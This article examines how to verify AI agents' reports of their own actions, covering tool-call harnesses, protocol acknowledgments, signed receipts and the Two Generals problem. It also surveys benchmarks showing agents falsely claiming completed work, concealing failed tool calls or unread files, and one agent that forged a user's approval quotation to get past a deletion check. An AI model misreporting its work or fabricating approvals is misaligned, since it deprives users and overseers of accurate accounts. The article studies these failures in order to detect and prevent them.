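# Acknowledgments, receipts and commit protocols for checking what AI agents say they did

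## What an agent's report is and what would make it checkable

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps and acts on other computer systems. Businesses let agents answer customers, change records, send email and move money. At the end of a task, the agent usually writes a short prose report of what it did. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *MCAIR* that users increasingly rely on this report instead of reviewing the steps behind it. The report is sometimes false, as when an agent writes that it sent an email but no email went out.

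Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. When one bank's computer sends another a request to move money, it has no access to the other bank's ledger, and either the request or the reply may get lost. Distributed systems, the study of how machines cooperate over unreliable networks, has standard solutions: acknowledgments, identifiers that make requests safe to repeat, and protocols by which several parties commit together or not at all. Payment companies also keep signed records. The question is how far these mechanisms can tie an agent's report to evidence that the model could not have written itself.

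### From request to report

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, says the model "never runs anything on its own". To act, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. A separate program, the *harness* (some papers call it the runtime), carries out the operation, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop normally ends when the model answers without making a tool call. The harness is mostly the developer's own code, though Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers.

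Suppose a shop has sold a customer a faulty product. A member of staff tells the shop's agent to refund the customer 40 dollars and to email a confirmation. The run might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model the request, with descriptions of a refund tool and an email tool.
2. The model writes a call to the refund tool with the order number and the amount.
3. The harness sends the request to a payment service and waits.
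4. The payment service replies with a refund number and the status "pending", and the harness copies the reply into the conversation.
5. The model writes a call to the email tool. The harness hands the message to a mail service, which replies that it has accepted it.
6. The model writes: "I've refunded the $40 and emailed the customer to confirm."

Unlike the final sentence, the two tool calls have *side effects*, meaning changes outside the conversation. The model generates that sentence the same way it generates all its other text, and no part of the loop compares it with the replies from the two services. The model could have written the same sentence if the payment service had refused the refund, or if the model had never called the email tool.

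Even a report that matches the replies can be wrong, because a reply is whatever the tool's developer chose to return. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool result consists of the call's identifier, some content and an optional error flag, though one of the valid examples has no content. The sample email tool in OpenAI's guide *Function calling* prints the address and the message on the screen, sends nothing, and returns the status "sent". The tool is a placeholder for developers to replace, and a comment in the code states that it doesn't send the email. The guide's sample final answer still includes "I've sent that email to Bob."

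Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and services. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' release post for the current version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. An MCP connection runs between a client, which is a connector inside the application that the user runs, and a server, such as one that a payment company operates. The client requests a list of tools from the server, the model picks one, the client sends the call, the server returns a result, and the client passes the result to the model.

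Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates requirements ("must") from recommendations ("should"), and most of what bears on reports is only recommended. A server marks a failed operation with an error flag in the result, and clients *should* show such errors to the model. Clients *may* also show it errors in the request itself, such as an unknown tool name, but this is only optional. A client can therefore follow the standard without showing the model that its call failed. The standard also recommends, but does not require, logging tool use for audit and asking the user to confirm sensitive operations. The result of a failed call still has the type "complete", because that field only distinguishes it from a result that asks for more input. A program that checks only that field could mistake a rejected refund for a finished one.

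None of these rules cover the prose that the model writes afterwards. MCP has also had no sessions since the July 2026 version, so a server cannot tell from the connection that two calls belong together. To link several calls, a developer has the server issue an identifier, which the model then has to include in later calls. When a later call depends on an earlier one, the link between them can therefore be text that the model writes.

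### Four kinds of claim

An agent's report such as "I've refunded the $40 and emailed the customer to confirm" makes several kinds of claims, and evidence that settles one can leave another unsettled.

A *call claim* is the claim that the agent made a particular tool call and got a particular reply. The harness handled both the call and the reply, so its log can show whether the claim is true, provided the model cannot write to the log. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors that agents make with no attacker involved, has a category for reports that contradict the tool's reply. In one example, an email tool returns a failure and the agent tells the user that the email was sent. In another, three of five files upload and the agent reports that all five did. The benchmark's annotators label the action and the later report separately, which seems right because an agent may act correctly and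 then misreport what it did.

An *effect claim* is the claim that a side effect happened exactly once. Here, that means the shop refunded the customer 40 dollars, and not 80 because the harness repeated a request after a slow reply. The harness log isn't enough to check this, because it shows only the payment service's response at the time, and a "pending" refund can still fail an hour later. The evidence has to come from whoever keeps the ledger, after the ledger has changed. With OpenAI's placeholder tool, the call claim is true but the effect claim is false.

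An *outcome claim* is a claim that the agent achieved what the member of staff wanted, which in this case is that the customer has the money back and knows it. The claim can be false even if every service involved worked correctly, because the confirmation may be in a spam folder or the refund may have gone to the wrong one of two orders. OpenAI's guide recommends a partial remedy for the wrong-order problem. When the order number is already known, the code should supply it and the model should call the refund tool with no arguments. The evidence for an outcome is held by the customer, or by the staff member who knows which order they meant, and for many outcomes nobody issues a record.

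The last kind is the *absence claim*, that the agent did not do or did not find something, such as "I made no other charges" or "this order had no earlier refund". A record of one event cannot show that there were no others. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) addresses the same problem in experiments on agents, where a researcher might leave out bad runs without saying so. The researcher signs a list of all planned runs before the first one starts, so that others can tell if one is missing. When Zhu and Chang withheld the final record of one run out of 30, their checking program returned "inconclusive" for coverage and did not pass the other 29 as a full set. The shop would similarly need a complete log of the agent's requests and assurance that the agent cannot reach the payment service without going through the log. Security engineers call this second condition *complete mediation*.

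Zhu and Chang also give a general test for whether evidence is good enough for a claim. For a possible course of events $x$, let $E(x)$ be the evidence it leaves behind and $c(x)$ whether the claim is true. The evidence is sufficient exactly when, for any two courses of events $x$ and $y$,

$$c(x) \neq c(y) \ \Longrightarrow\ E(x) \neq E(y).$$

A claim can be checked only if the events that make it true leave different evidence from the events that make it false. Suppose a payment service accepts a refund in two runs, pays it in one, and later cancels it in the other because the shop's balance is too low. If the harness kept only the first reply, both runs leave the same evidence. That reply is enough to check the claim that the agent made the call, but not the claim that the refund was paid. Signing the reply would protect it from alteration but would not add the missing information. In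 Zhu and Chang's own comparison, a generic signed receipt determined none of the 12 claims they cared about.

### Verifiable by construction

A system is *verifiable by construction* if it can show an action as completed only when a valid record from a source other than the model supports that claim. The system checks for this record before showing the user anything. In the shop's case, the screen would show "refund completed" only once the harness held a record from the payment service with the right order, the right amount and a final status. Until then, it would show "refund requested", regardless of what the model had written.

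The closest published design is probably the one in *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026). To finish, the agent must submit a certificate that lists each claim in its answer and the records behind it. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then checks the certificate against a list of required claims that the agent did not write. Every required claim must be present, and each record cited must exist, belong to this task, indicate success and cover the right entity and dates. Finally, the program recomputes the claimed value from the records. If any check fails, the agent has to keep working.

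Liu tested this on 288 snapshots of agent runs with deliberately planted faults. The checker approved none of them. A language model that read the full record of each run (Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model by now) approved 56, and it also withheld approval from 18 of 36 sound runs. Liu chose faults that break known completion requirements, which the checker enforces, so its result is less impressive than it looks. The tasks were also limited to lookups and calculations on synthetic data. Liu says the guarantee doesn't cover real-world effects or the authenticity of the records, so checking a refund would also require some reason to believe that the record came from the payment service.

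*SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a memory system for agents, uses a simpler version of the same idea. It stores the agent's statement that it has finished, but the code never reads that statement when deciding whether to stop. A separate checker, which the agent cannot edit, makes that decision.

The records would come from mechanisms that engineers already use for other purposes:

- An *acknowledgment* is a reply confirming that the other side received, accepted or acted on a message (and a lot depends on which of these it confirms).
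- An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the client sends with a request so that the service carries out repeats of it at most once.
- A *read-back* is a query after a write, such as asking the payment service whether the refund now exists.
- In *two-phase commit*, all participants first promise that they can commit, and a coordinator then tells them all to commit or all to abort.
- A *staged effect* is a side effect that the harness prepares and then holds back until a decision to commit, for instance an email that waits for the refund.
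- *Compensation* is a later action meant to undo or offset an earlier one, such as a second email that corrects the first.
- A *receipt* is a record of an action, signed with a key the model does not hold; in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the harness signs one for every call it executes, so the model cannot forge one for a call that never happened.

### Auditing, training and honesty

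One alternative to this machinery is to let the agent report freely and audit afterwards. An audit is easier to add to an existing system, and it can turn up problems that nobody thought to specify in advance. But by the time it finds the false report, the shop may have told the customer that the money is on its way. Xu and colleagues make the same complaint about language models as judges, which they describe as inherently after the fact. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), such judges also tend to take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent finished the task, and a false report of success contains such a message.

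The other option is to make the model more honest, or at least more careful. Instructions alone can help a lot. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed models a failed tool call and asked for a response. When the instructions required separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action, unsupported claims of success fell from 22.8% of responses to 0.8%. That may well be enough for low-stakes work. But the model still fills in the evidence field itself, so a reader who doubts the report has nothing independent to check it against.

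Training can go further than instructions. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe work at OpenAI in which the model writes a "confession" after its answer, and the confession is rewarded only for honesty. The hope is that admitting a fault is easier than keeping up an elaborate lie. They found that the model is more likely to fail to confess when it was confused than when it misbehaved on purpose. In the refund example, an agent that misread "pending" as "paid" would not know it had a mistake to confess.

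Such an agent is not lying, either. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses the established definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to accept as true. It is often unclear what, if anything, a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot tell what the model takes to be true. A checkable report can be verified without knowing what the agent believes, but verifying it does not make the agent more honest. Even if a perfect check ensured that every "completed" on the screen was true, a deceptive agent could still mislead the staff about anything the check does not cover, such as why it refunded one customer and not another.

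It helps, then, to define false reports without mentioning belief, as Xu and colleagues do with two yes-or-no judgments. The first, $\phi_{\text{exec}}$, is 1 if the record of the run supports the claim that the agent did the task as required. The second, $\phi_{\text{report}}$, is 1 if the agent claims or strongly implies in its report that it did. The report is unfaithful when $\phi_{\text{exec}} < \phi_{\text{report}}$. An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both and counts as faithful. Xu and colleagues do not treat a mismatch as evidence of intent to deceive.

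*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measures something slightly different, *false success*, in which the agent claims completion but the actual state of the system shows otherwise. OpenAI's placeholder email tool illustrates the difference. The agent's report is faithful to its record, which contains the reply "sent", but it is a false success because no email exists. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, so a log that the model cannot edit is enough to expose it. Exposing the false success in the email example requires evidence about the mail service itself.

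## How often agents report work they did not do

Studies of false success usually put agents in a simulated company and inspect its database afterwards, while studies of overclaims compare the agent's report with the log of tool calls. Both kinds of study have found many false reports. Most of the percentages are shares of the runs in which the agent had already fallen short, not of all runs, so they are easy to misread.

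### Reports that contradict the database

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani compared agents' closing messages with the final database in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent changes flights, handles returns or troubleshoots phones. A program then checks whether the database matches the correct result. A missing refund would fail this check, as would one the agent paid twice after a slow reply.

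The agents, from eight model families, failed 1,730 of the runs. Advani searched the closing messages of those runs for set phrases. "Successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Advani labeled about a fifth of the messages ambiguous because they contained both kinds of phrase or neither. In a check of 200 failed runs, human labels matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

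| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

Agents that failed a retail task claimed success nearly half the time, but about one in ten of all retail conversations ended with a false report. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

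The benchmark grades the whole task, so some of the 616 false successes may be cases where the agent truthfully reported an effect, such as a refund, but got another part of the order wrong. The customer still has a problem in those cases, but a receipt for the refund would not reveal it.

Telecom was the exception, with 79% of failures ending in an honest admission. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system. In telecom, the simulated customer can act too, and can check the state independently. If an agent wrongly announces a fix, the customer may reply that the phone still doesn't work. This fits the idea that agents report more honestly when a second party can see the state. But the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom tasks also differ in other ways. They may call for different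 phrases, since they involve repairs rather than refunds, and agents failed them only half as often.

Advani repeated the comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark of personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so there was no prose to interpret. Of 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) carried the status "success". This is again a share of failures, and it excludes runs that ended with no status and two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. The models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are also several generations old, so 75.8% is a poor guide to how often a current agent would do this. The result does confirm that the tau2-bench finding didn't come from the choice of phrases. In a typical AppWorld false success, the agent read data repeatedly, changed nothing, and declared the task complete.

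### Why model judges miss false successes

A shop could ask a second language model to read each transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on 295 of the tau2-bench runs and scored them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a judge gives every run a suspicion score $s$. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting as half:

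$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{false}} > s_{\text{true}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{false}} = s_{\text{true}}).$$

A judge that always ranks the pair correctly scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5. The best score in the study was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Checklists and instructions to go through the run step by step didn't help much. Giving the judge the full task specification, which even the agent had not seen, didn't help much either. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.632 with it.

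The judges seem to have relied on tone. Three of them gave lower failure scores, by 0.27 to 0.36 points, to runs that confidently claimed completion than to runs that admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Advani also compared how the judges scored false successes and honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a perfect judge would rate them equally, giving a result of 0.5. The actual results were between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually found the honest failure more suspicious.

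Advani also reports that judges did badly on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but this is much weaker evidence because the test contained only failed runs. A judge that correctly marked every run as failed would have scored 0.5. The judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also old, and a current model might score well above 0.65. It still couldn't recover facts missing from the transcript, such as whether a mail tool that returned "sent" had sent anything.

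Advani trained a much simpler program, a classifier based on word frequencies, which did better than the judges and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the flagged runs would be false alarms. The classifier did much worse when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed the verdict in roughly 20 to 25% of cases, for classifiers and judges alike. The classifier is a reasonable way to choose which refunds to check first, but someone still has to check them against the ledger.

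### Reviews of unopened files

*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) relays an anecdote from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Anthropic's coding agent 80 files to check and repair. The agent supplied a full report and said all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how common such overclaims are. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review jobs: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. All of the jobs are feasible, since the tools work and the files fit in each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). Nobody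 tells the agent to cut corners, and the prompt asks it to say how it scoped its review.

The researchers ran twelve models up to 20 times on each job, for 1,140 runs in total. Eight were proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, run in their makers' own coding tools. The other four were open-weight models run in Claude Code.

A file counted as "touched" if the output of a tool call included at least one line found nowhere else in the collection. This standard is deliberately very lenient towards the agents. An agent could touch a thousand-line file with a keyword search that returned one such line, and files that a helper agent had read also counted. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% still read less than half of the lines. If a file was not touched, the agent never saw any of its distinctive content.

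Even so, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched. Smyth and colleagues then sorted these 774 incomplete runs by what the agent told the user:

- In 52.8%, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.
- In 27.5%, it made no such claim but did not mention the gap either.
- In 19.6%, it admitted that the review was partial.

Claims and omissions together make up 80.4%, which the researchers call misleading, or about 55% of all 1,140 runs. A language model sorted the reports, but its task was much easier than that of Advani's judges because it received a list of the untouched files and only had to decide whether each report was consistent with it.

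The share of incomplete runs that misled the user ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but in 65.9% it didn't mention that the work was incomplete. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47% of its runs, more than any other model, but claimed a complete review in 73.6% of the rest.

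The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each job. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. The overclaiming agents missed more mostly because they had not seen the relevant lines. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all of the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed even more defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that some files remained. The comparison pools jobs of different difficulty, so the ratio of 1.8 between the miss rates of overclaiming and complete runs is rough.

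In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told six of the models either to delegate parts of the work to helper agents or to do everything themselves. Delegation improved coverage, but between 83% and 100% of the reviews that stayed incomplete misled the user, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share rose with delegation. An agent that delegates has to rely on its helpers' reports, so their unchecked claims can also enter the final summary.

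The rates probably overstate what happens on ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues built large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They caution against applying the figures to agent tasks in general, and five jobs are a small sample. But a shop that asks an agent to go through 80 complaints and refund the valid ones is giving it a job uncomfortably similar to those tested.

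### What developers report

Developers now test for false reports before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a classifier named "Lying about its own work". It screens training runs for final reports that contradict what the model did. On training tasks also used for earlier models, it flagged 0.59% of runs for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

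That is hundreds of times lower than the OverclaimBench figures, but the two don't contradict each other. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, and its percentage is out of all runs, including those in which the model did the work and had nothing to misreport. OverclaimBench uses long, tedious jobs, and its 80.4% covers only unfinished ones. The fall from 0.59% to 0.18% is more informative than either number alone because the same classifier was used on both models for the same tasks.

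Anthropic also scores "false completion claims" in an automated audit. One model sets up about 4,100 simulated sessions to probe the model under test, and another grades the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 made fewer such claims than its predecessors. The scores are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often a user will see a false report, and the audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and teams of agents. The model may also notice that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of model internals found that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has said little about whether this raises or lowers the scores.

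OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that counts misleading final messages in coding tasks, including false reports of completed actions and of checks that the model never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, produced them four times as often as Astra. In another test, where the model needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products use to prevent it, so the ratios are more informative than absolute rates would be.

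OpenAI tested conditions closer to everyday use by replaying the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of the tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives "overclaiming success" as a typical example of low-severity misbehaviour, but the monitor covers 11 categories, so false reports account for only part of these figures.

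The newer models seem to report their work more honestly, but it is hard to say how much more. The OverclaimBench results cover the previous generation, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and not Fable 5.1 or Astra.

### Possible causes

Failed tool calls are the best-established trigger of false reports. In the *Failure-Transparent Agents* experiment, showing models a failed call was enough to produce unsupported claims of success. Smyth and colleagues cite work in which Guo and colleagues broke tools and removed files, and found that agents would conceal the obstacle and report success. Because the experimenters caused the failures themselves, there is little doubt that the failures triggered the false reports. It is less clear why a model doesn't mention the failure.

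Agents can also ignore the result of a tool call that worked. In *ToolFailBench* (2026), Soni gave 19 models 750 tasks in which a simulated tool returned a value that contradicted what the model would probably have remembered or guessed. The median model, excluding two that called tools whether or not they needed to, ignored the returned value in about 12% of finance tasks and under 1% of cybersecurity tasks. Soni links the higher rate in finance to stock prices and similar numbers, for which a model already has a plausible value. An agent that expects refunds to go through might likewise ignore a reply of "pending", though this is a guess.

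Neither explanation covers OverclaimBench, where the tools worked and the agents simply stopped reading.

Another possible cause is the way harnesses shorten long histories. Since a model can take in only a limited amount of text, many harnesses replace completed steps with summaries. TechNewsWorld's *The Safety Feature That Taught an LLM to Lie*, by the software founder Avi Cavale, describes a coding agent that began to report that it had closed issues when it had not called any tool. This happened only in long sessions with heavily shortened histories. Cavale attributes this to summaries that kept sentences like "Done" but dropped the tool calls behind them, so the history contained many examples in which writing "Done" was enough to finish a task.

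The developers tried to fix this by adding a line listing the tools the agent had used to each summary. The model then started writing those lines itself, again without calling the tools. Once the false lines entered the history, they looked the same as the real ones and served as further examples. The developers eventually solved the problem by keeping the actual record of tool calls, which the harness stores separately from the model's text.

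The story is plausible, since language models readily continue patterns in the text before them. But it is one founder's account of one system, with no measurements, and long sessions differ from short ones in more than their summaries. Testing the explanation would require running the same long sessions with full and with shortened histories and counting the false reports. The practical lesson, that a check is flawed if it accepts text from the model as proof, has better support because another system had the same flaw. Anthropic describes an agent that needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion and got past the check by supplying a quotation that the user had never written, although such workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

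The broadest explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Smyth and colleagues offer two versions. In the first, *specification gaming*, a grader gives a convincing summary a high score without being able to tell whether the work was done, so the model learns to write convincing summaries. In the second, *goal misgeneralization*, the grader makes no mistakes, but the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports. Training therefore never distinguishes finishing the work from saying it is finished. A model that has learned only to say so will still do the work until it meets a task long or tedious enough to skip.

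The two versions need different fixes. To prevent specification gaming, graders need to see the record of the run as well as the summary. That would not help with goal misgeneralization, which requires training the model on tasks it cannot finish and rewarding it for admitting that it didn't finish them.

Some evidence supports the general idea. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed the false claims of its 2025 model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct. This evidence doesn't show that the same pressure produced the false reports in OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues say they did not test. One of Advani's results also seems to conflict with the idea. If agents overclaim because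 honest work takes more effort, false reports should become more common as tasks get harder, but on AppWorld they fell from 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest.

In Nolan's article, the Amazon scientist Aditya Singhal offers an even more speculative explanation. He suggests that human graders first taught models to write long answers because they look thorough. Developers then pushed for brevity to save money, he suggests, which led models to do less than they were asked without reporting it.

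OpenAI acted on its diagnosis of o3 by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure, which is the appropriate fix for goal misgeneralization. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 93.6% of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete.

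## What an acknowledgment proves

The simplest outside evidence for an agent's report is a service's reply to a request. In the refund example, the mail service replies that it has accepted the confirmation email, and the agent writes that it has emailed the customer. Whether the reply supports the agent's claim depends on exactly what the mail service acknowledged.

### Four replies to one email

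An email passes through several systems on its way to the customer, and each can produce its own acknowledgment.

| Reply | Who sends it | What it establishes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | The harness | The model called the email tool | Call claim: "I tried to email the customer" |
| "Queued" | The shop's mail provider | The provider has the message | Limited effect claim: "Our mail provider has the email" |
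| "250 OK" | The customer's mail server | The server took the message | Effect claim: "I sent the email" |
| A personal answer | The customer | The customer read the message | Outcome claim: "The customer knows about the refund" |

A provider that has queued a message may still decide not to send it, for instance because earlier mail to the same address bounced.

"250 OK" is a stronger reply because it places an obligation on the server. Under the internet rules reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Reliable Mail Receipt*, a server that sends this code accepts responsibility for delivering or relaying the message. It must not lose the message because of a later crash, and it must mail a notice if delivery fails.

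The code alone doesn't show how far the email got, though. If the harness hands the message over by SMTP, the protocol mail servers use among themselves, the shop's own provider also answers "250 OK". A notice of failed delivery may arrive hours after the agent has finished, in a mailbox the agent never reads. Moore (2003) defines an SMTP extension that lets the sender request delivery notices and attach information identifying the original message, so a harness could match each notice to a tool call.

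Wormly's *250 OK Response* points out that a spam filter can block an email even after the server has accepted it. Most customers won't bother to confirm that they have read an email.

### Status codes and error flags

Most services that agents use reply over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and each reply has a numeric status code. Code 200 means the request succeeded, while 202 means only that the server accepted it for processing. According to the definition reproduced in *202 Accepted*, the server may never act on the request, and the code is "intentionally noncommittal". HTTP has no way to send a second code later, so the reply should tell the agent where to check the request's status.

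RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) quotes a rule that a server should answer a deletion request with 202 if the deletion will probably succeed but hasn't happened yet, and with 200 or 204 if it has.

A 200 response doesn't always mean that the requested action is complete. A payment service might send one because it has created a refund record, even if that record's status is "pending". The harness therefore has to read the body of the reply as well as the status code.

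The error flag in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar weakness, because it is optional. MCP's software kit for Kotlin treats a missing flag as success. If a tool catches an error and returns the text "refund refused" without setting the flag, the call counts as successful.

Developers can avoid some of this by declaring an output schema, a fixed format for a tool's results. The schema could require a status field with a few permitted values, such as "queued" and "delivered". Under the Model Context Protocol, the server must then return results in that format, and clients should check that it does. Ordinary code could read the status without interpreting prose. But a schema only constrains the form of the reply, so a placeholder tool that sends nothing could still return "delivered".

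### Status reports for long-running tasks

Some operations take too long for the client to wait. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an official extension that lets a server answer a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. The client then checks the task's status periodically. The server must durably store the task before returning the identifier, so the identifier shows that the server has both received and recorded the request.

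A task's status is "working", "input_required", "completed", "failed" or "cancelled". "Completed" includes tool calls that returned an error flag, because "failed" is only for errors at the protocol level. If the payment service rejects the refund and the tool flags the error, the task still ends as "completed".

This reverses the earlier rule, described in Model Context Protocol's documentation for its C# kit, that a flagged tool error made the task "failed". Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, presents the change as a clearer separation between protocol errors and task errors, which is reasonable. But a developer who updates an old harness and keeps its test for success will now count refused refunds as successful. The result type, a separate field, can also mislead developers because it is "complete" in every answer to a status query, even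 when the task is still "working".

Cancellation is also easy to misreport. The server has to acknowledge a request to cancel, but it doesn't have to stop the work, and the task may still finish. An agent that receives this acknowledgment and writes "I cancelled the refund" may be wrong. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, documents this limit in *strands.tools.mcp.mcp types*, which says that the "cancelled" field "confirms local cancellation, not that remote execution stopped".

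The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents delegate work to other agents. The shop's agent might use it to pass the refund to the payment company's agent. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Its task states are closer to ordinary English. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "submitted" as successfully submitted and acknowledged, "completed" as finished successfully, and "failed" as finished with an error.

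A2A's weakness is that the client sees only the states the other agent reports, not its tools or records. Ghumare presents a sample server that reports "completed" once the agent's function returns, whatever the result contains. It is only a "hello world" example, but a refund agent built the same way would turn a language model's false claim of success into an official-looking status.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also forbids clients from treating messages as a reliable channel for critical information, because a client that loses its connection may miss some. A warning that the refund failed therefore belongs in the task's status or its formal output. The other agent can notify the client of status changes, but it only has to attempt each delivery once. The client's reply to a notification confirms only that the client received it.

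### The Two Generals problem

Any of these replies can get lost. The harness then can't tell whether the service did nothing or did the work and sent a reply that never arrived. The Two Generals problem shows that no number of extra messages, such as an acknowledgment of the acknowledgment, can fix this.

In the version told in *two generals and time machines*, Alice and Bob command armies on either side of an enemy. They will win only if both attack, and they can communicate only by letters that cross enemy territory. Alice proposes an attack at dawn. Bob agrees, but he doesn't know whether his answer arrived, so he can't be sure that Alice will attack. If Alice confirms, she has the same doubt about her confirmation. The database researcher Jim Gray apparently called this the "Generals Paradox" in 1978 lecture notes, according to a reader's comment on Financial Cryptography (2004).

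To prove this, suppose there were a protocol of $n$ messages, sent in turn, under which the generals always make the same decision and both attack if every message arrives. Let $r_k$ be the run in which the first $k$ messages arrive and all later ones get lost.

Compare $r_k$ with $r_{k-1}$. Whoever sends message $k$ has received the same messages in both runs, and hears nothing afterwards in either. The sender therefore makes the same decision in both. Because the generals always agree, the other general's decision must also be the same in both. If $d(r)$ is their shared decision in run $r$, it follows that

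$$d(r_n) = d(r_{n-1}) = \cdots = d(r_1) = d(r_0).$$

Both attack in $r_n$, so both must also attack in $r_0$, where no message arrived. In $r_0$ Bob has the same information he would have if Alice had never planned an attack, so he would attack in that case too, alone. This contradicts the assumption that the generals always agree, so no such protocol exists.

The result rules out any fixed exchange after which the harness and the payment service can both be certain that they agree, but one side can still get evidence of what happened. If the service pays the refund and its reply arrives, the harness has evidence of the payment. The service has no confirmation that the reply arrived, but the agent's report only requires evidence on the shop's side.

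The harness can also repeat its request until it gets a reply. If every message has some minimum chance of getting through, a reply will almost certainly arrive eventually, but it could take any amount of time. Repeating a refund request is safe only if the service recognizes repeats, which idempotency keys let it do. Until a reply arrives, the accurate report is that the outcome is unknown.

Another option is to accept less than certainty. In *The Two Generals Problem*, Alice commits to attacking no matter what and wants to be 99% sure that Bob will join her. If the enemy catches each messenger independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $m$ messengers gets through is $1 - p^m$. When $p$ is one half, seven messengers are enough, because $1 - 1/128$ is about 99.2%. But network failures are often not independent. If the payment service is down for an hour, seven requests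 sent within a minute will all fail.

### The end-to-end argument

Even if no message is ever lost, an acknowledgment can come from the wrong part of the system. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that some functions can be implemented completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system. A lower layer, such as the network, can provide a partial version that improves performance, but the applications still need their own check.

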